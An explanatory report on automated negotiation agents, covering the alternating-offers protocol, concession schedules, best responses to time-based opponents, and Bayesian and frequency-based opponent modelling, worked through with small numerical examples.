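# Adaptive negotiation strategies: inferring an opponent's limit and preferences from its offers

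## How two agents bargain by exchanging offers

In automated negotiation, a computer program replaces at least one of the human negotiators. The program, called an agent, acts for a party such as a buyer, a seller or a company department. It exchanges offers with an opponent until the two agree or time runs out. An agent with an adaptive negotiation strategy uses the opponent's offers to estimate what the opponent wants and how far it will concede, and then concedes only as much as a deal requires.

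An agent has to estimate its opponent's limit and preferences because the opponent won't reveal them. *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) describes an early example, in which software agents for British Telecom's sales, design, legal and surveying departments bargained with one another over the steps in preparing a customer's quotation. One of them also bargained with outside credit-checking firms over the price, quality and timing of the check and the penalty for breaking the contract. Each agent kept its valuations, constraints and reasoning private, so at the outset no agent could know whether a deal existed that both sides would accept.

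This ignorance has led to a large literature on opponent models, which are an agent's running estimates of the other side's preferences, limit or future offers. *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx, Hindriks and colleagues, 2016) surveys the techniques for building them. Researchers also compare whole strategies in a regular tournament, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, which *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) credits with giving the field its tradition of head-to-head comparison.

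### The alternating-offers protocol

A protocol lays down which moves each side may make, and when. For two parties the standard one, according to *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025), is the alternating-offers protocol. Agent 1 proposes a complete deal, with one option chosen for every issue under negotiation. Agent 2 can accept, which ends the negotiation with that deal, or it can reply with an offer of its own, and then agent 1 faces the same choice. Either side may also break off. There is a deadline T, which designers measure in rounds or in clock time, and if neither agent has accepted anything by then, the negotiation ends without a deal. (With three or more parties a stacked version of the protocol applies, in which each agent in turn may accept the latest offer or make a new one.)

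In the version that Faratin and colleagues used, an offer commits the agent that made it until the other side answers with a counter-offer, so an agent cannot make an offer to test the reaction and then withdraw it. The protocol also doesn't allow arguments, threats or explanations, so during the negotiation an agent can learn about its opponent only from offers and refusals.

### What a deal is worth to each side

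Each agent ranks the possible deals with a utility function, u1 for agent 1 (the agent whose strategy is in question) and u2 for agent 2 (the opponent). The function assigns every offer a number from 0 to 1. The usual form is linear additive:

u(ω) = Σj wj · vj(ωj)

Here ωj is the option that offer ω contains for issue j, vj scores that option from 0 to 1, and wj is the issue's weight. The weights add up to 1. Because an agent can value each issue separately and add up the results, the form is convenient but cannot represent a buyer who wants the long warranty only if the machine is second-hand.

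Two sides can both gain from trading concessions when they weight the issues differently. Suppose a client and a supplier must settle a price and a delivery date. The client wants a low price (weight 0.7) and fast delivery (weight 0.3). The supplier wants a high price (weight 0.4) and slow delivery (weight 0.6). If they meet halfway on both issues, and a halfway option scores 0.5, each gets a utility of 0.5. If they agree on a low price and slow delivery, the client gets 0.7 and the supplier 0.6. Each does better by conceding completely on the issue it cares less about.

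An offer is Pareto-optimal when no other offer would improve it for one side without making it worse for the other. Low price with slow delivery is Pareto-optimal, unlike the halfway deal. In a haggle over price alone, every offer is Pareto-optimal, since every pound one side gains is a pound the other loses. Economists call this a split-the-pie negotiation. Sometimes both sides want the same outcome on an issue, so they don't need to bargain over it. Faratin and colleagues borrow an example from the negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa, in which a police officers' union and a city hall discovered in mid-negotiation that they both wanted the police commissioner fired.

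### Walking away and waiting

An agent's reservation value (rv1 or rv2) is the utility it gets if the negotiation ends without a deal. A seller with a second buyer waiting has a high reservation value. Any deal worth less than this value is worse than no deal. The reservation value also changes which deals are worth proposing. *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2024) shows this with two friends choosing a restaurant. Bo has time to make one proposal to Ace and a guess at how likely Ace is to accept each option.

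| Bo's proposal | Utility to Bo | Chance that Ace accepts | Expected utility, no backup | Expected utility, backup worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Italian | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Fast food | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

If Bo gets nothing when Ace refuses, the safe proposal is best. If Bo has a meal in the freezer worth 0.2, the expected value of each proposal rises by 0.2 times the chance that Ace refuses it. This is enough to reverse the whole ranking, so Bo should ask for sushi, even though Ace will probably say no.

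Delay can also reduce the value of a deal. Many models represent this with a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, so that a deal worth u at the start is worth δ^t · u after t rounds. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020), a literature review, describes a small δ as high time pressure and δ = 1 as no time pressure.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that discounting can settle a split-the-pie negotiation by itself, with no deadline, if each side knows everything about the other. Suppose the proposer can secure a share x of the pie. The responder would propose in the next round, so it will accept anything worth at least δx now, where δ is the discount factor. That leaves the proposer 1 − δx, and solving x = 1 − δx gives x = 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, the first proposer gets about 0.53. As δ approaches 1, the split approaches half and half, which John Nash had derived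 in 1950 from conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* still builds an efficiency benchmark on Rubinstein's result. But the calculation requires the opponent's discount factor and preferences, which the British Telecom agents did not have.

### Seven possible deals

Take a negotiation with seven possible offers and no discounting, in which each agent has a reservation value of 0.30.

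| Offer | u1 (agent 1) | u2 (opponent) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| E | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| F | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| G | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The opponent would do better with no deal than with A, and agent 1 would do better with no deal than with F. The other five offers leave both agents better off than no deal. However, G is dominated, because C and D each give both agents more. The other six offers, including A and F, are Pareto-optimal.

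The opponent also has a target value, β2 = 0.50. A target value is the lowest utility an agent will concede to by the deadline under its strategy, and it may be higher than the reservation value. Offer B is worth 0.35 to the opponent, which is more than the 0.30 it gets from no deal but less than its target, so it will refuse B through the last round.

An agent's reservation value comes from its circumstances, but it chooses its target. If it always settles for its reservation value, any opponent patient enough to wait gets almost the entire gain. Stopping at 0.50 loses the agent some deals but ensures that it gets at least 0.50 from those it makes. Refusing B can therefore be reasonable, though it is a serious mistake if B turns out to be the only deal available. The limit that matters to Agent 1 is the lowest utility its opponent will actually accept, here 0.50, whether a target or a reservation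 value sets it. Agent 1 sees only refusals, which look the same in either case.

### Conceding on a schedule

Most strategies start by asking for a lot and come down. The least utility an agent demands for itself at time t is its aspiration level, λ(t). In the notation of de Jonge (2025), in *Introduction to Automated Negotiation*, a free textbook that grew from three chapters in May 2025 to eight in November 2026, a common schedule is

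λ(t) = (α − β)(1 − (t/T)^(1/γ)) + β

At t = 0 the formula gives α, the opening demand, which is often 1. At t = T it gives β, the target value. The exponent governs the path between them: with γ = 1 the demand falls in a straight line, with γ below 1 it stays high and drops late, and with γ above 1 most of the concession comes early. Let agent 1 have α = 1, β = 0.40 and γ = 0.5, with a deadline of 100 rounds. In round 50, t/T is 0.5 and the exponent 1/γ is 2, so

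λ(50) = 0.60 × (1 − 0.25) + 0.40 = 0.85

Halfway to the deadline, agent 1 has made only a quarter of the concession it is going to make. Other values of γ, with α and β unchanged, give quite different negotiators:

| γ | Round 25 | Round 50 | Round 75 | Round 90 | Round 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
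| 2 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

In a time-based strategy, the aspiration level follows a fixed schedule like these, whatever the opponent does. Faratin and colleagues introduced such concession functions to automated negotiation, in a polynomial form equivalent to the one above and in an exponential form. Their curves always end at the reservation value, while de Jonge's ends at a target the designer chooses. They write β for the shape parameter that de Jonge writes as γ.

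They called the strategies with a small shape parameter Boulware, after Lemuel Boulware, a General Electric executive famous for opening union talks with a final offer, and those with a large one Conceder. A Boulware agent is easy to confuse with a hardheaded one. A hardheaded strategy concedes very little even at the deadline, usually because its target value is high. In round 90 the agent in the table's top row demands 0.79, and a hardheaded agent with β = 0.80 and γ = 1 demands 0.82. Ten rounds later the Boulware agent has collapsed to 0.40 while the hardheaded one has stopped at 0.80. (Faratin and colleagues partly blur the difference themselves, since they remark that Boulware tactics presume a narrow range to concede over, so that the last offer is not far from the first.)

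A time-based agent sets its demands without regard to the opponent, but the imitative tactics that Faratin and colleagues also defined respond to the opponent's offers. In one version, relative tit-for-tat, the agent copies the opponent's last concession proportionally. If a seller cuts the price from 100 to 90, a buyer who had bid 45 multiplies the bid by 100/90 and offers 50. The buyer does this without estimating the lowest price the seller would take. An adaptive strategy needs such an estimate, because it resets its own target value β1 according to what it has learned about the opponent.

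### From a demand to an offer

Several offers may be worth at least the aspiration level λ(t) to the agent. When λ is 0.60, agent 1 can propose A, B, C, D or G. The standard rule is to propose the one that the agent estimates the opponent will like best. In the example that is D, worth 0.75 to the opponent. G would give agent 1 less than D and the opponent much less. Under this rule, agent 1 gives up no more than it had already decided to, and the opponent is more likely to accept. If the estimate of u2 is good, the agent also tends towards Pareto-optimal offers without having to compute which offers are Pareto-optimal. An agent that misjudges the opponent's priorities may well propose G.

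Researchers therefore divide a negotiating agent into three parts. The bidding strategy sets the aspiration level and picks the offer. The opponent model supplies the estimates, in most designs from the opponent's earlier offers. The acceptance strategy decides when to accept an offer. A simple strategy accepts any offer worth at least λ(t), while the agents of Faratin and colleagues accept when the incoming offer is worth more to them than the counter-offer they were about to send. This division lets researchers study one part while holding the others fixed. For example, Florijn and colleagues look for the best sequence of bids and take the acceptance probabilities as given.

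In this example, two complete agents bargain over the seven offers. Agent 1 follows the schedule with β = 0.40 and γ = 0.5, while the opponent lowers its demand linearly from 1 to its target of 0.50. Each estimates the other's preferences correctly and accepts any offer that meets its current demand. Agent 1 proposes A for the first 40 rounds, then B, and C from round 58 onwards. The opponent opens with F, then switches to E in round 20 and to D in round 50. Agent 1 rejects D at first because it still demands more than 0.65. In round 77 its demand falls to 0.644 and it accepts D.

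Both agents have done far better than their reservation values, and the deal is Pareto-optimal. Agent 1 gets 0.65. If it had kept proposing C, which is worth 0.80 to it, the opponent would have conceded enough under its schedule to accept C in round 90.

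## The best response to an opponent with a fixed limit

Agent 1 accepted D in round 77, thirteen rounds before the opponent would have agreed to C. It had fixed its target of 0.40 without considering the opponent. Against a time-based opponent, whose demands fall on a fixed schedule, one can calculate what the target should have been. De Jonge does this by looking for a best response, the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent strategy. The calculation requires the opponent's utility function u2 and target β2.

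### The best deal the opponent will ever accept

Take all the offers that are worth at least β2 to the opponent. The best attainable deal, ω*, is the one among them that agent 1 values most:

ω* = argmax u1(ω), over all offers ω with u2(ω) ≥ β2

If two offers tie, agent 1 chooses the one the opponent prefers. In the seven-offer example, β2 is 0.50, so C, D, E, F and G qualify. Of these, agent 1 values C most, at 0.80, so ω* is C.

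Agent 1 can't do better than ω*. At time t, a time-based opponent proposes and accepts only offers worth at least λ2(t) to it, and λ2(t) never drops below β2. Any agreement is therefore worth at least β2 to the opponent, and ω* is by definition agent 1's favourite among such deals.

Agent 1 can also do as well as this. The opponent's demand falls to β2 by the deadline, and ω* is worth at least β2 to the opponent, so the demand must at some point reach u2(ω*). From then on the opponent will accept ω*. In the example, λ2(t) = 1 − 0.5 · t/T, and the opponent values C at 0.55. Its demand reaches that level in round 90. If agent 1 has not accepted a worse offer by then and proposes C, it gets 0.80.

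A best response is therefore to concede to u1(ω*) and no further, which means setting β1 = 0.80. This assumes that ω* is worth more to agent 1 than its reservation value; if it isn't, agent 1 should walk away. When agent 1 demands 0.80, it can propose A, B or C, and the usual rule for choosing offers selects C because the opponent likes it best.

Many other strategies do equally well. Agent 1 could propose C from the first round, or propose A for 89 rounds and then switch to C. The opponent's schedule doesn't depend on agent 1's offers, so only the final deal matters. Starting high does no harm here and leaves room for a better deal if the opponent's limit turns out to be lower than agent 1 thought.

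*Optimal Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Incomplete Information*, by Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, gives an early version of the argument for price alone. The seller lowers its price over time and reaches its reservation price at its deadline, so a buyer with a later deadline only needs to concede up to that price. Because price is the only issue, the seller's limit is also the buyer's best deal. With several issues, the limit alone does not identify the best deal, because many packages can satisfy it. In the example, both C and G satisfy the opponent's limit, but G is worth 0.20 less to agent 1. The general version therefore needs u2 as well as β2.

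### What the proof assumes

The proof is short because it makes strong assumptions, most importantly that the opponent's schedule doesn't depend on agent 1's offers. An opponent playing a strict form of tit-for-tat, however, concedes only when agent 1 has just conceded. If agent 1 opens with A and waits, the opponent waits too, and both end up with 0.30. Such an opponent has no fixed β2 for agent 1 to discover, because how far it concedes depends on what agent 1 does. The same problem arises if the opponent raises its target because it expects agent 1 to adapt.

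There must also be time for the last exchange, and the standard concession schedule may not leave enough. With α = 1, β = 0.80 and γ = 0.5, agent 1 proposes A up to round 70 and B from round 71 to round 99. Its demand reaches 0.80 only in round 100, the last round, so it proposes C once. If the deadline is in clock time and the opponent is slow to answer, there may be no deal. A designer can avoid this by having the schedule reach its target a few rounds early.

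The two sides may also have different deadlines. Suppose the opponent spreads the same concession over 200 rounds, but agent 1 has to finish in 100. In round 100 the opponent still demands 0.75, and the best deal available is D. The best available deal then depends on how far the opponent has conceded by the earlier of the two deadlines, not on its eventual target.

Fatima and colleagues studied a buyer who knows the seller has one of two deadlines, both before the buyer's own, but doesn't know which. The buyer gains from delay, so it wants to agree as late as possible. It can raise its offer to the seller's reservation price by the earlier date, which is safe, or by the later date, which yields more but ends in no deal if the seller leaves early. In their main experiment, waiting for the later date was better on average when the chance of the early deadline was about 0.3 or less. A longer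 gap between the dates raised that threshold. If the seller's deadline might be later than the buyer's, their strategy has the buyer concede all the way to its own reservation price, because the seller may not have come down to its own reservation price by the time the buyer must leave.

Agent 1 also has to know both β2 and u2. If it knows that β2 is 0.50 but believes B is worth 0.55 to the opponent when its true value is 0.35, it will hold out for B and end with no deal, just as if it had misjudged the limit.

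Finally, the proof assumes that a deal is worth as much in round 90 as in round 1.

### The cost of a wrong estimate

Suppose agent 1 knows u2 exactly but must estimate β2, whose true value is 0.50. It calculates ω* from its estimate and insists on that deal.

| Estimate of β2 | Deal agent 1 insists on | What agent 1 gets | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 or less | A | 0.30 (no deal) | 0.50 |
| Above 0.10, up to 0.35 | B | 0.30 (no deal) | 0.50 |
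| Above 0.35, up to 0.55 | C | 0.80 | 0 |
| Above 0.55, up to 0.75 | D | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Above 0.75, up to 0.90 | E | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Above 0.90 | None; it walks away | 0.30 (no deal) | 0.50 |

If agent 1 estimates the opponent's limit at 0.60, it settles for D and loses 0.15. If it estimates 0.30, it loses 0.50 because it holds out for B and the opponent never agrees. Small errors make no difference here, but only because there are few possible deals and wide gaps between them.

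A negotiation over price has no such gaps. Suppose a seller will accept as little as £80 for something worth £100 to the buyer. If the buyer estimates the seller's limit at £81 and pays that, they overpay by £1 but still gain £19. If they estimate it at £79 and refuse to pay more, they lose the deal and the £20 they could have gained, so this error costs twenty times as much as the first.

Agent 1 may avoid the loss from an overestimate by conceding gradually, which gives the opponent a chance to accept an outcome better for agent 1 than it expected. Agent 1 loses 0.15 if it accepts D as soon as the opponent proposes it, in round 50. If it instead lowers its demand linearly, reaching 0.65 only at the deadline, it will propose C from round 58 onwards, and the opponent will accept C in round 90.

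An underestimate has no such remedy. If the opponent has judged agent 1's preferences correctly, it proposes C itself from round 90 onward, but agent 1 rejects it every time because it is waiting for B.

How bad this is depends on agent 1's alternative to an agreement. If that alternative is worth 0.75, agent 1 would lose only 0.05 by holding out for B. An agent that has a poor alternative and is unsure of β2 has reason to aim a little lower than its best guess suggests.

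### When delay is expensive

The discount factor δ now applies again, and time runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline. The opponent still lowers its demand from 1 to 0.50 at a constant rate. For each deal in the table, agent 1 has no reason to wait beyond the earliest moment at which the opponent will accept it. B is not in the table because the opponent never accepts it.

| Deal | Opponent accepts from | u1 without discounting | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.2 |
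|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | t = 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| E | t = 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| D | t = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| C | t = 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.19 |

With δ = 0.5, C is worth 0.43 by the time agent 1 can get it, while D at the halfway point is worth 0.46, so the best response is now to settle for D. The best response switches from C to D at a δ of about 0.6, and to E under even heavier discounting.

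In general, agent 1 now has to choose a deal and a time together, maximising δ^t · u1(ω) subject to u2(ω) ≥ λ2(t). This makes estimation harder, because agent 1 needs to know the opponent's whole concession curve, λ2(t), rather than just its final target. For example, suppose an opponent has the same target of 0.50 but concedes very late, with γ = 0.1. It won't accept D until t = 0.93, when D is worth only 0.34 to agent 1 at δ = 0.5. It accepts C at t = 0.99, when C is worth 0.40. Agent 1 should wait for C after all against this opponent, because most of the delay has already happened by the time D is available.

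In *Using Gaussian Processes to Optimise Concession in Complex Negotiations against Unknown Opponents*, Williams, Robu and colleagues turned this calculation into a working strategy. Their agent uses the value to it of the opponent's past offers to forecast the value of later ones, with a margin of error. It picks the future time t* at which the expected discounted value of these offers is highest. Then it picks the utility u* to ask for at that time, weighing the gain from a higher demand against the lower chance of acceptance. The agent measures everything in its own utility, so it doesn't need to estimate u2.

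Williams and colleagues' agent moves in a straight line from its current target towards u*, and recalculates t* and u* as new offers come in. They thought that jumping straight to u*, or keeping the current target until t*, was too extreme for a forecast that might be wrong. They contrast their strategy with an earlier forecasting strategy by Brzostowski and Kowalczyk, which had no discounting and so assumed that the best time to agree was the deadline.

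A version of the agent came third in the 2011 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition. *IAMhaggler2011* (Williams, Robu and colleagues, 2013) describes the agent's concession as a best response to the opponent's predicted behaviour. The quality of that response therefore depends on the accuracy of the prediction.

### Optimal against whom?

Even with perfect information, this result applies to only one opponent. Insisting on 0.80 is the best agent 1 can do when β2 is 0.50. If β2 were 0.30, agent 1 would give up 0.10 by insisting on 0.80, because the opponent would have agreed to B. If β2 were 0.60, agent 1 would end up with 0.30 when it could have had D. No single target is best against all three opponents, which is why agent 1 needs to adapt.

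Renting, Hoos and Jonker (2020), in *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies*, start from the premise that no single strategy is best. They built an agent with adjustable settings and used a search program to tune those settings for a particular set of opponents and negotiation scenarios. In a tournament against past competitors, the tuned agent earned 5.1% more than the next-best one. The tuned agent does well on average over a group of opponents, but it may fall some way short of the best response to any one of them.

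The best response changes more sharply when the opponent also chooses its strategy carefully. In *Bargaining with Deadlines*, Sandholm and Vulkan (1999) analysed two rational agents dividing a gain, each with a deadline the other doesn't know. In equilibrium, where each agent's strategy is a best response to the other's, the only outcome is that both agents wait until the earlier deadline, and the agent with that deadline then concedes everything.

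The reason is that any offer to share the gain reveals something about the agent that makes it. An agent with plenty of time could wait, so an offer suggests an early deadline, and the side that receives it does better to hold out for more. If the other side accepts, the agent that made the offer learns that it offered too much. A time-based opponent makes such revealing offers throughout the negotiation because it follows a schedule, and agent 1's 0.80 depends on the opponent continuing to make them.

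## Learning the opponent's utility function from its offers

Agent 1 needs the opponent's utility function u2 to calculate its best response, but it sees only the opponent's offers, not how much the opponent values them. Suppose a supplier proposes a high price with fast delivery, which is its best option on price and its worst on delivery. This is a small concession if the supplier cares mainly about price, but a very large one if it cares mainly about delivery.

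Agent 1 has to assume something about how its opponent bargains to tell these two suppliers apart. The original form of Bayesian learning assumes the opponent's demands decrease along a known line. Frequency analysis assumes the opponent asks most often for the options it likes and is slowest to move on the issues it cares about. If the assumption is badly wrong, the estimate can be worse than no estimate.

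### A list of possible utility functions

The standard Bayesian method comes from Hindriks and Tykhonov's 2008 paper *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, which showed how an agent could learn both the issue weights and the preferences within each issue during a single negotiation. Their agent keeps a list of hypotheses, where each hypothesis h is a complete candidate for u2 and has a probability. Every new offer raises the probability of the hypotheses that fit it and lowers that of the rest. Earlier Bayesian agents had learned an opponent's reservation price in single-issue negotiations, or had picked the opponent's profile from a short list that everyone knew in advance.

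Hindriks and Tykhonov generate their list from assumptions about the structure of preferences. They assume that u2 is linear additive, so each hypothesis specifies the issue weights wj and the evaluation functions vj.

Hindriks and Tykhonov consider only the possible rankings of the issues when estimating the weights. With n issues, the issue with rank r (where the most important has rank n) gets the weight 2r/(n(n + 1)), so four issues always have the weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in some order. If an opponent actually gives price a weight of 0.9, the nearest hypothesis gives it only 0.4. Hindriks and Tykhonov accept this error because earlier work had argued that knowing the ranking is usually enough to find good trades.

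An evaluation function can have one of three shapes. It can rise in a straight line, as a seller's does over price, fall in a straight line, as a buyer's does, or form a triangle that peaks at some option in between. A buyer who needs exactly 500 units would have a triangular function over quantity. Because the agent averages over all its hypotheses, it can also represent many other shapes. If rising and falling lines are equally probable, for example, their average is flat, which describes an opponent that doesn't care about the issue.

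Any average of these shapes has a single hump, so the agent cannot represent an opponent that likes both extremes and dislikes the middle, such as a job candidate who would rather start immediately or after the summer than in between. The shapes also need options with a natural order, such as prices, so they don't work for paint colours.

### Updating on one offer

The agent now needs to know how well an offer fits each hypothesis. Hindriks and Tykhonov assume that the opponent follows a time-based strategy and opens with its favourite deal. With a straight concession line, the utility that the opponent should be asking for at time t is

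p(t) = 1 − c · t/T

where c is the total amount the opponent will concede by the deadline. Hindriks and Tykhonov's own line loses 0.05 per round, so it reaches zero in round 20. They expected a negotiation to take about 5 to 30 moves.

If hypothesis h is true, the offer ω is worth u_h(ω) to the opponent. The closer this is to p(t), the better the hypothesis fits. The agent measures the fit with a normal density:

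P(ω | h) = 1/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−(u_h(ω) − p(t))² / (2σ²))

The spread σ expresses how far the agent expects a real opponent to stray from the line. Bayes' rule then multiplies each hypothesis's probability by its fit and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(h | ω) = P(h) · P(ω | h) / Σg P(g) · P(ω | g)

Suppose agent 1 already knows that the supplier prefers high prices and slow delivery. It considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under "price first" the weights are 0.8 for price and 0.2 for delivery, and under "delivery first" they are reversed. (The ranking formula would give two-thirds and one-third, but these numbers make the arithmetic easier.) Halfway to the deadline, the supplier offers a high price with fast delivery. This offer is worth 0.8 to the supplier under "price first" and 0.2 under "delivery first".

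Let c = 0.4 and σ = 0.2. The line puts the supplier's demand at 0.8, exactly as "price first" predicts. "Delivery first" is off by 0.6, so its density is smaller by a factor of exp(0.6²/(2 × 0.2²)) = exp(4.5), or about 90. The probability of "price first" rises from 0.50 to 0.99.

The agent's estimate of u2 is the average over the hypotheses, with each one counted according to its probability:

û2(ω) = Σh P(h) · u_h(ω)

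Before the update, agent 1 estimated that a high price with fast delivery and a low price with slow delivery were each worth 0.50 to the supplier. After the update, its estimates are 0.79 and 0.21, so it has learned to offer a higher price in exchange for faster delivery.

The strength of this inference depends heavily on σ. With σ = 0.4, the same offer would favour "price first" by only about 3 to 1. With σ = 0.1, the ratio would be about 66 million to 1, and a later offer pointing the other way would barely change the agent's estimate. Hindriks and Tykhonov warn that an agent too sure of its opponent's tactics may learn the wrong preferences.

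### What the agent learns depends on the assumed line

In the example, agent 1 assumed without evidence that c was 0.4. Other values of c lead to different conclusions from the same offer.

| Assumed c | When the supplier makes the offer | Utility expected on the line | What the offer favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Round 50 of 100 | 0.8 | Price first, 90 to 1 |
| 0.6 | Round 50 | 0.7 | Price first, 20 to 1 |
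| 0.8 | Round 50 | 0.6 | Price first, 4.5 to 1 |
| 1.0 | Round 50 | 0.5 | Neither |
| 1.0 | Round 70 | 0.3 | Delivery first, 20 to 1 |

With c = 1, the assumed concession line puts the supplier's target utility at 0.5 halfway through the negotiation. The offer's utility under each hypothesis differs from that target by 0.3, so the offer favours neither. Twenty rounds later the target has dropped to 0.3, and the same offer now favours "delivery first". If the supplier actually cares about price and is conceding slowly, agent 1 becomes confident that it cares about delivery instead.

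More offers of the same kind won't correct a wrong assumption about how the opponent concedes over time. If a supplier repeats the same price for 30 rounds, the update multiplies together 30 pieces of evidence as if they were independent. Each repetition in the later rounds then makes the agent more confident in its mistake.

Chang and Fujita (2023), in *A Scalable Opponent Model Using Bayesian Learning for Automated Bilateral Multi-issue Negotiation*, replaced the line with a much weaker assumption, that the opponent tends to concede over time. Their model compares each offer with the one before it. A hypothesis loses probability if it implies that the new offer is worth more to the opponent than the last one, and the larger the implied rise, the more it loses. There is no penalty if the implied value stays the same or falls.

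Suppose the supplier opens with its ideal deal and then offers a high price with fast delivery. Its utility falls from 1 to 0.8 under "price first" and from 1 to 0.2 under "delivery first". Both are concessions, so the offer doesn't favor either hypothesis. Suppose the supplier then switches to a low price with slow delivery. Under "price first" its utility falls from 0.8 to 0.2, but under "delivery first" it rises from 0.2 to 0.8. A rise is unlikely if the opponent is conceding, so "price first" becomes more probable. The model learns less from each offer than one that assumes the correct concession line, but the agent no longer has to guess how fast the opponent concedes.

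### Too many hypotheses

A complete hypothesis combines one ranking of the issues with one shape for each issue, so n issues and m shapes give n! · m^n combinations. Two issues with three possible shapes give 18 combinations, while ten issues with five possible shapes give about 35 trillion, and the agent would have to update all of them after every offer.

The scalable version that Hindriks and Tykhonov propose in the same paper updates each weight and each evaluation function separately. For every issue, the agent keeps one set of probabilities over possible weights (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on) and another over possible shapes. To test a candidate for issue k, it fills in everything else with its current averages. It first adds up what the other issues contribute to the offer:

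û₋k(ω) = Σ w̄i · v̄i(ωi), over all issues i other than k

Here w̄i and v̄i are the average weight and average evaluation function for issue i. To test a candidate shape v for issue k, the agent estimates the offer's worth to the opponent as û₋k(ω) + w̄k · v(ωk), compares that estimate with the concession line, and applies Bayes' rule as before. It tests a candidate weight w in the same way, using û₋k(ω) + w · v̄k(ωk). Ten issues with eleven possible weights and five shapes each now require 160 candidates.

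For each new offer, the agent must use the averages from before that offer for every issue. Otherwise, its updates to later issues would depend on the changes it has just made to earlier ones. It also shouldn't learn weights from the opponent's opening offer, because the method assumes that this offer contains the opponent's best option on every issue and is therefore worth 1 whatever the weights are.

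Separate updating loses the connection between the weights. In the supplier example, with 0.2 and 0.8 as the only candidates for each weight and c = 0.4, the offer of a high price with fast delivery favours a price weight of 0.8 by 90 to 1, as before. But fast delivery scores zero for the supplier, so the delivery weight doesn't affect the offer's value, and the average for that weight stays at 0.50. The full method would have lowered it to 0.21. The separate averages, 0.79 for price and 0.50 for delivery, add up to 1.29 rather than 1. Agent 1 correctly ranks price above delivery but underestimates how much more the supplier cares about price.

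Hindriks and Tykhonov tested the method in negotiations. Their agent looked for offers that kept its own utility constant while raising the opponent's estimated utility, and lowered its demand by a fixed step when it found none. They compared it with two other strategies, ABMP and Trade-off. ABMP bases its concessions only on its own utility. Trade-off uses public knowledge about which options resemble each other to propose deals close to the opponent's last offer, and treats all issues as equally important. The opponent always played Trade-off.

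In a negotiation with four issues and 810,000 possible deals, the Bayesian agent got a utility of 0.83 as dealer, and the buyer got 0.76. A Trade-off dealer got 0.78 and its buyer 0.77, while an ABMP dealer got 0.64 and its buyer 0.56. In a five-issue job negotiation, only the Bayesian agents reached a deal close to Pareto-optimal. In a larger, ten-issue negotiation between a police officers' union and a city, with over seven million possible deals, the scalable version performed about as well as Trade-off and reached a somewhat better final agreement. Without prior knowledge of the domain, however, it sometimes made an offer that was much worse for both sides than one it had already made.

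The agent reached good deals against one type of opponent, but these results don't show how close its estimate was to the opponent's real preferences. Hindriks and Tykhonov left that question to later work. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) still uses their framework, keeping the hypotheses and the update and adding a language model that draws further evidence from what the opponent writes.

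### Counting instead

Frequency analysis needs no hypotheses and no concession line. The classic version comes from an agent named HardHeaded, by van Krimpen, Looije and Hajizadeh. Kuru, Doğru and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling*, set out its formulas. Each issue i has a score Si. Whenever the opponent's new offer contains the same option for issue i as its previous offer, the agent adds to that score:

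Si ← Si + (1 − t/T)

The amount shrinks over time because deadline pressure can force the opponent to concede even on issues it cares about. An issue's estimated weight is its share of the total score, Si / Σ Sj.

To estimate the value of each option within an issue, the agent counts how often that option has appeared in the opponent's offers and divides by the count of the issue's most frequent option.

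Consider the supplier from the first example in the report, with weights of 0.4 for a high price and 0.6 for slow delivery. It makes five offers:

| Time (t/T) | Price | Delivery | Same as in the last offer | Added to each score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | High | Slow | – | – |
| 0.2 | Medium | Slow | Delivery | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | Medium | Slow | Price and delivery | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | Low | Slow | Delivery | 0.4 |
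| 0.8 | Low | Medium | Price | 0.2 |

Price ends with a score of 0.8 and delivery with 1.8, so the estimated weights are 0.31 and 0.69, which is a good estimate from five offers. Slow delivery appears four times, medium once and fast never, which gives values of 1, 0.25 and 0. These are good estimates too.

The estimates for price are badly wrong. High appears once, and medium and low twice each, so the estimated values are 0.5, 1 and 1. According to the model, the supplier likes a low price twice as much as a high one. This error occurs because the supplier asked for a high price only once before it began to concede, and the method counts a concession as a preference.

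An opponent that concedes late causes less trouble here, because it spends most of the negotiation asking for what it wants. Suppose the supplier had repeated its opening offer ten more times at the start. A high price would then correctly have the highest count, with 11 against 2 and 2. But each repetition also adds nearly 1 to the scores of both issues, so the estimated weights move to 0.48 and 0.52. If the supplier never changed its offer, the estimated weights would be exactly equal, whatever its true priorities.

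An opponent that bids at random causes a different error. If price has ten options and delivery has two, a random bidder repeats its last price a tenth of the time and its last delivery option half the time. The estimated weights settle at about 0.17 for price and 0.83 for delivery, which reflect only the number of options.

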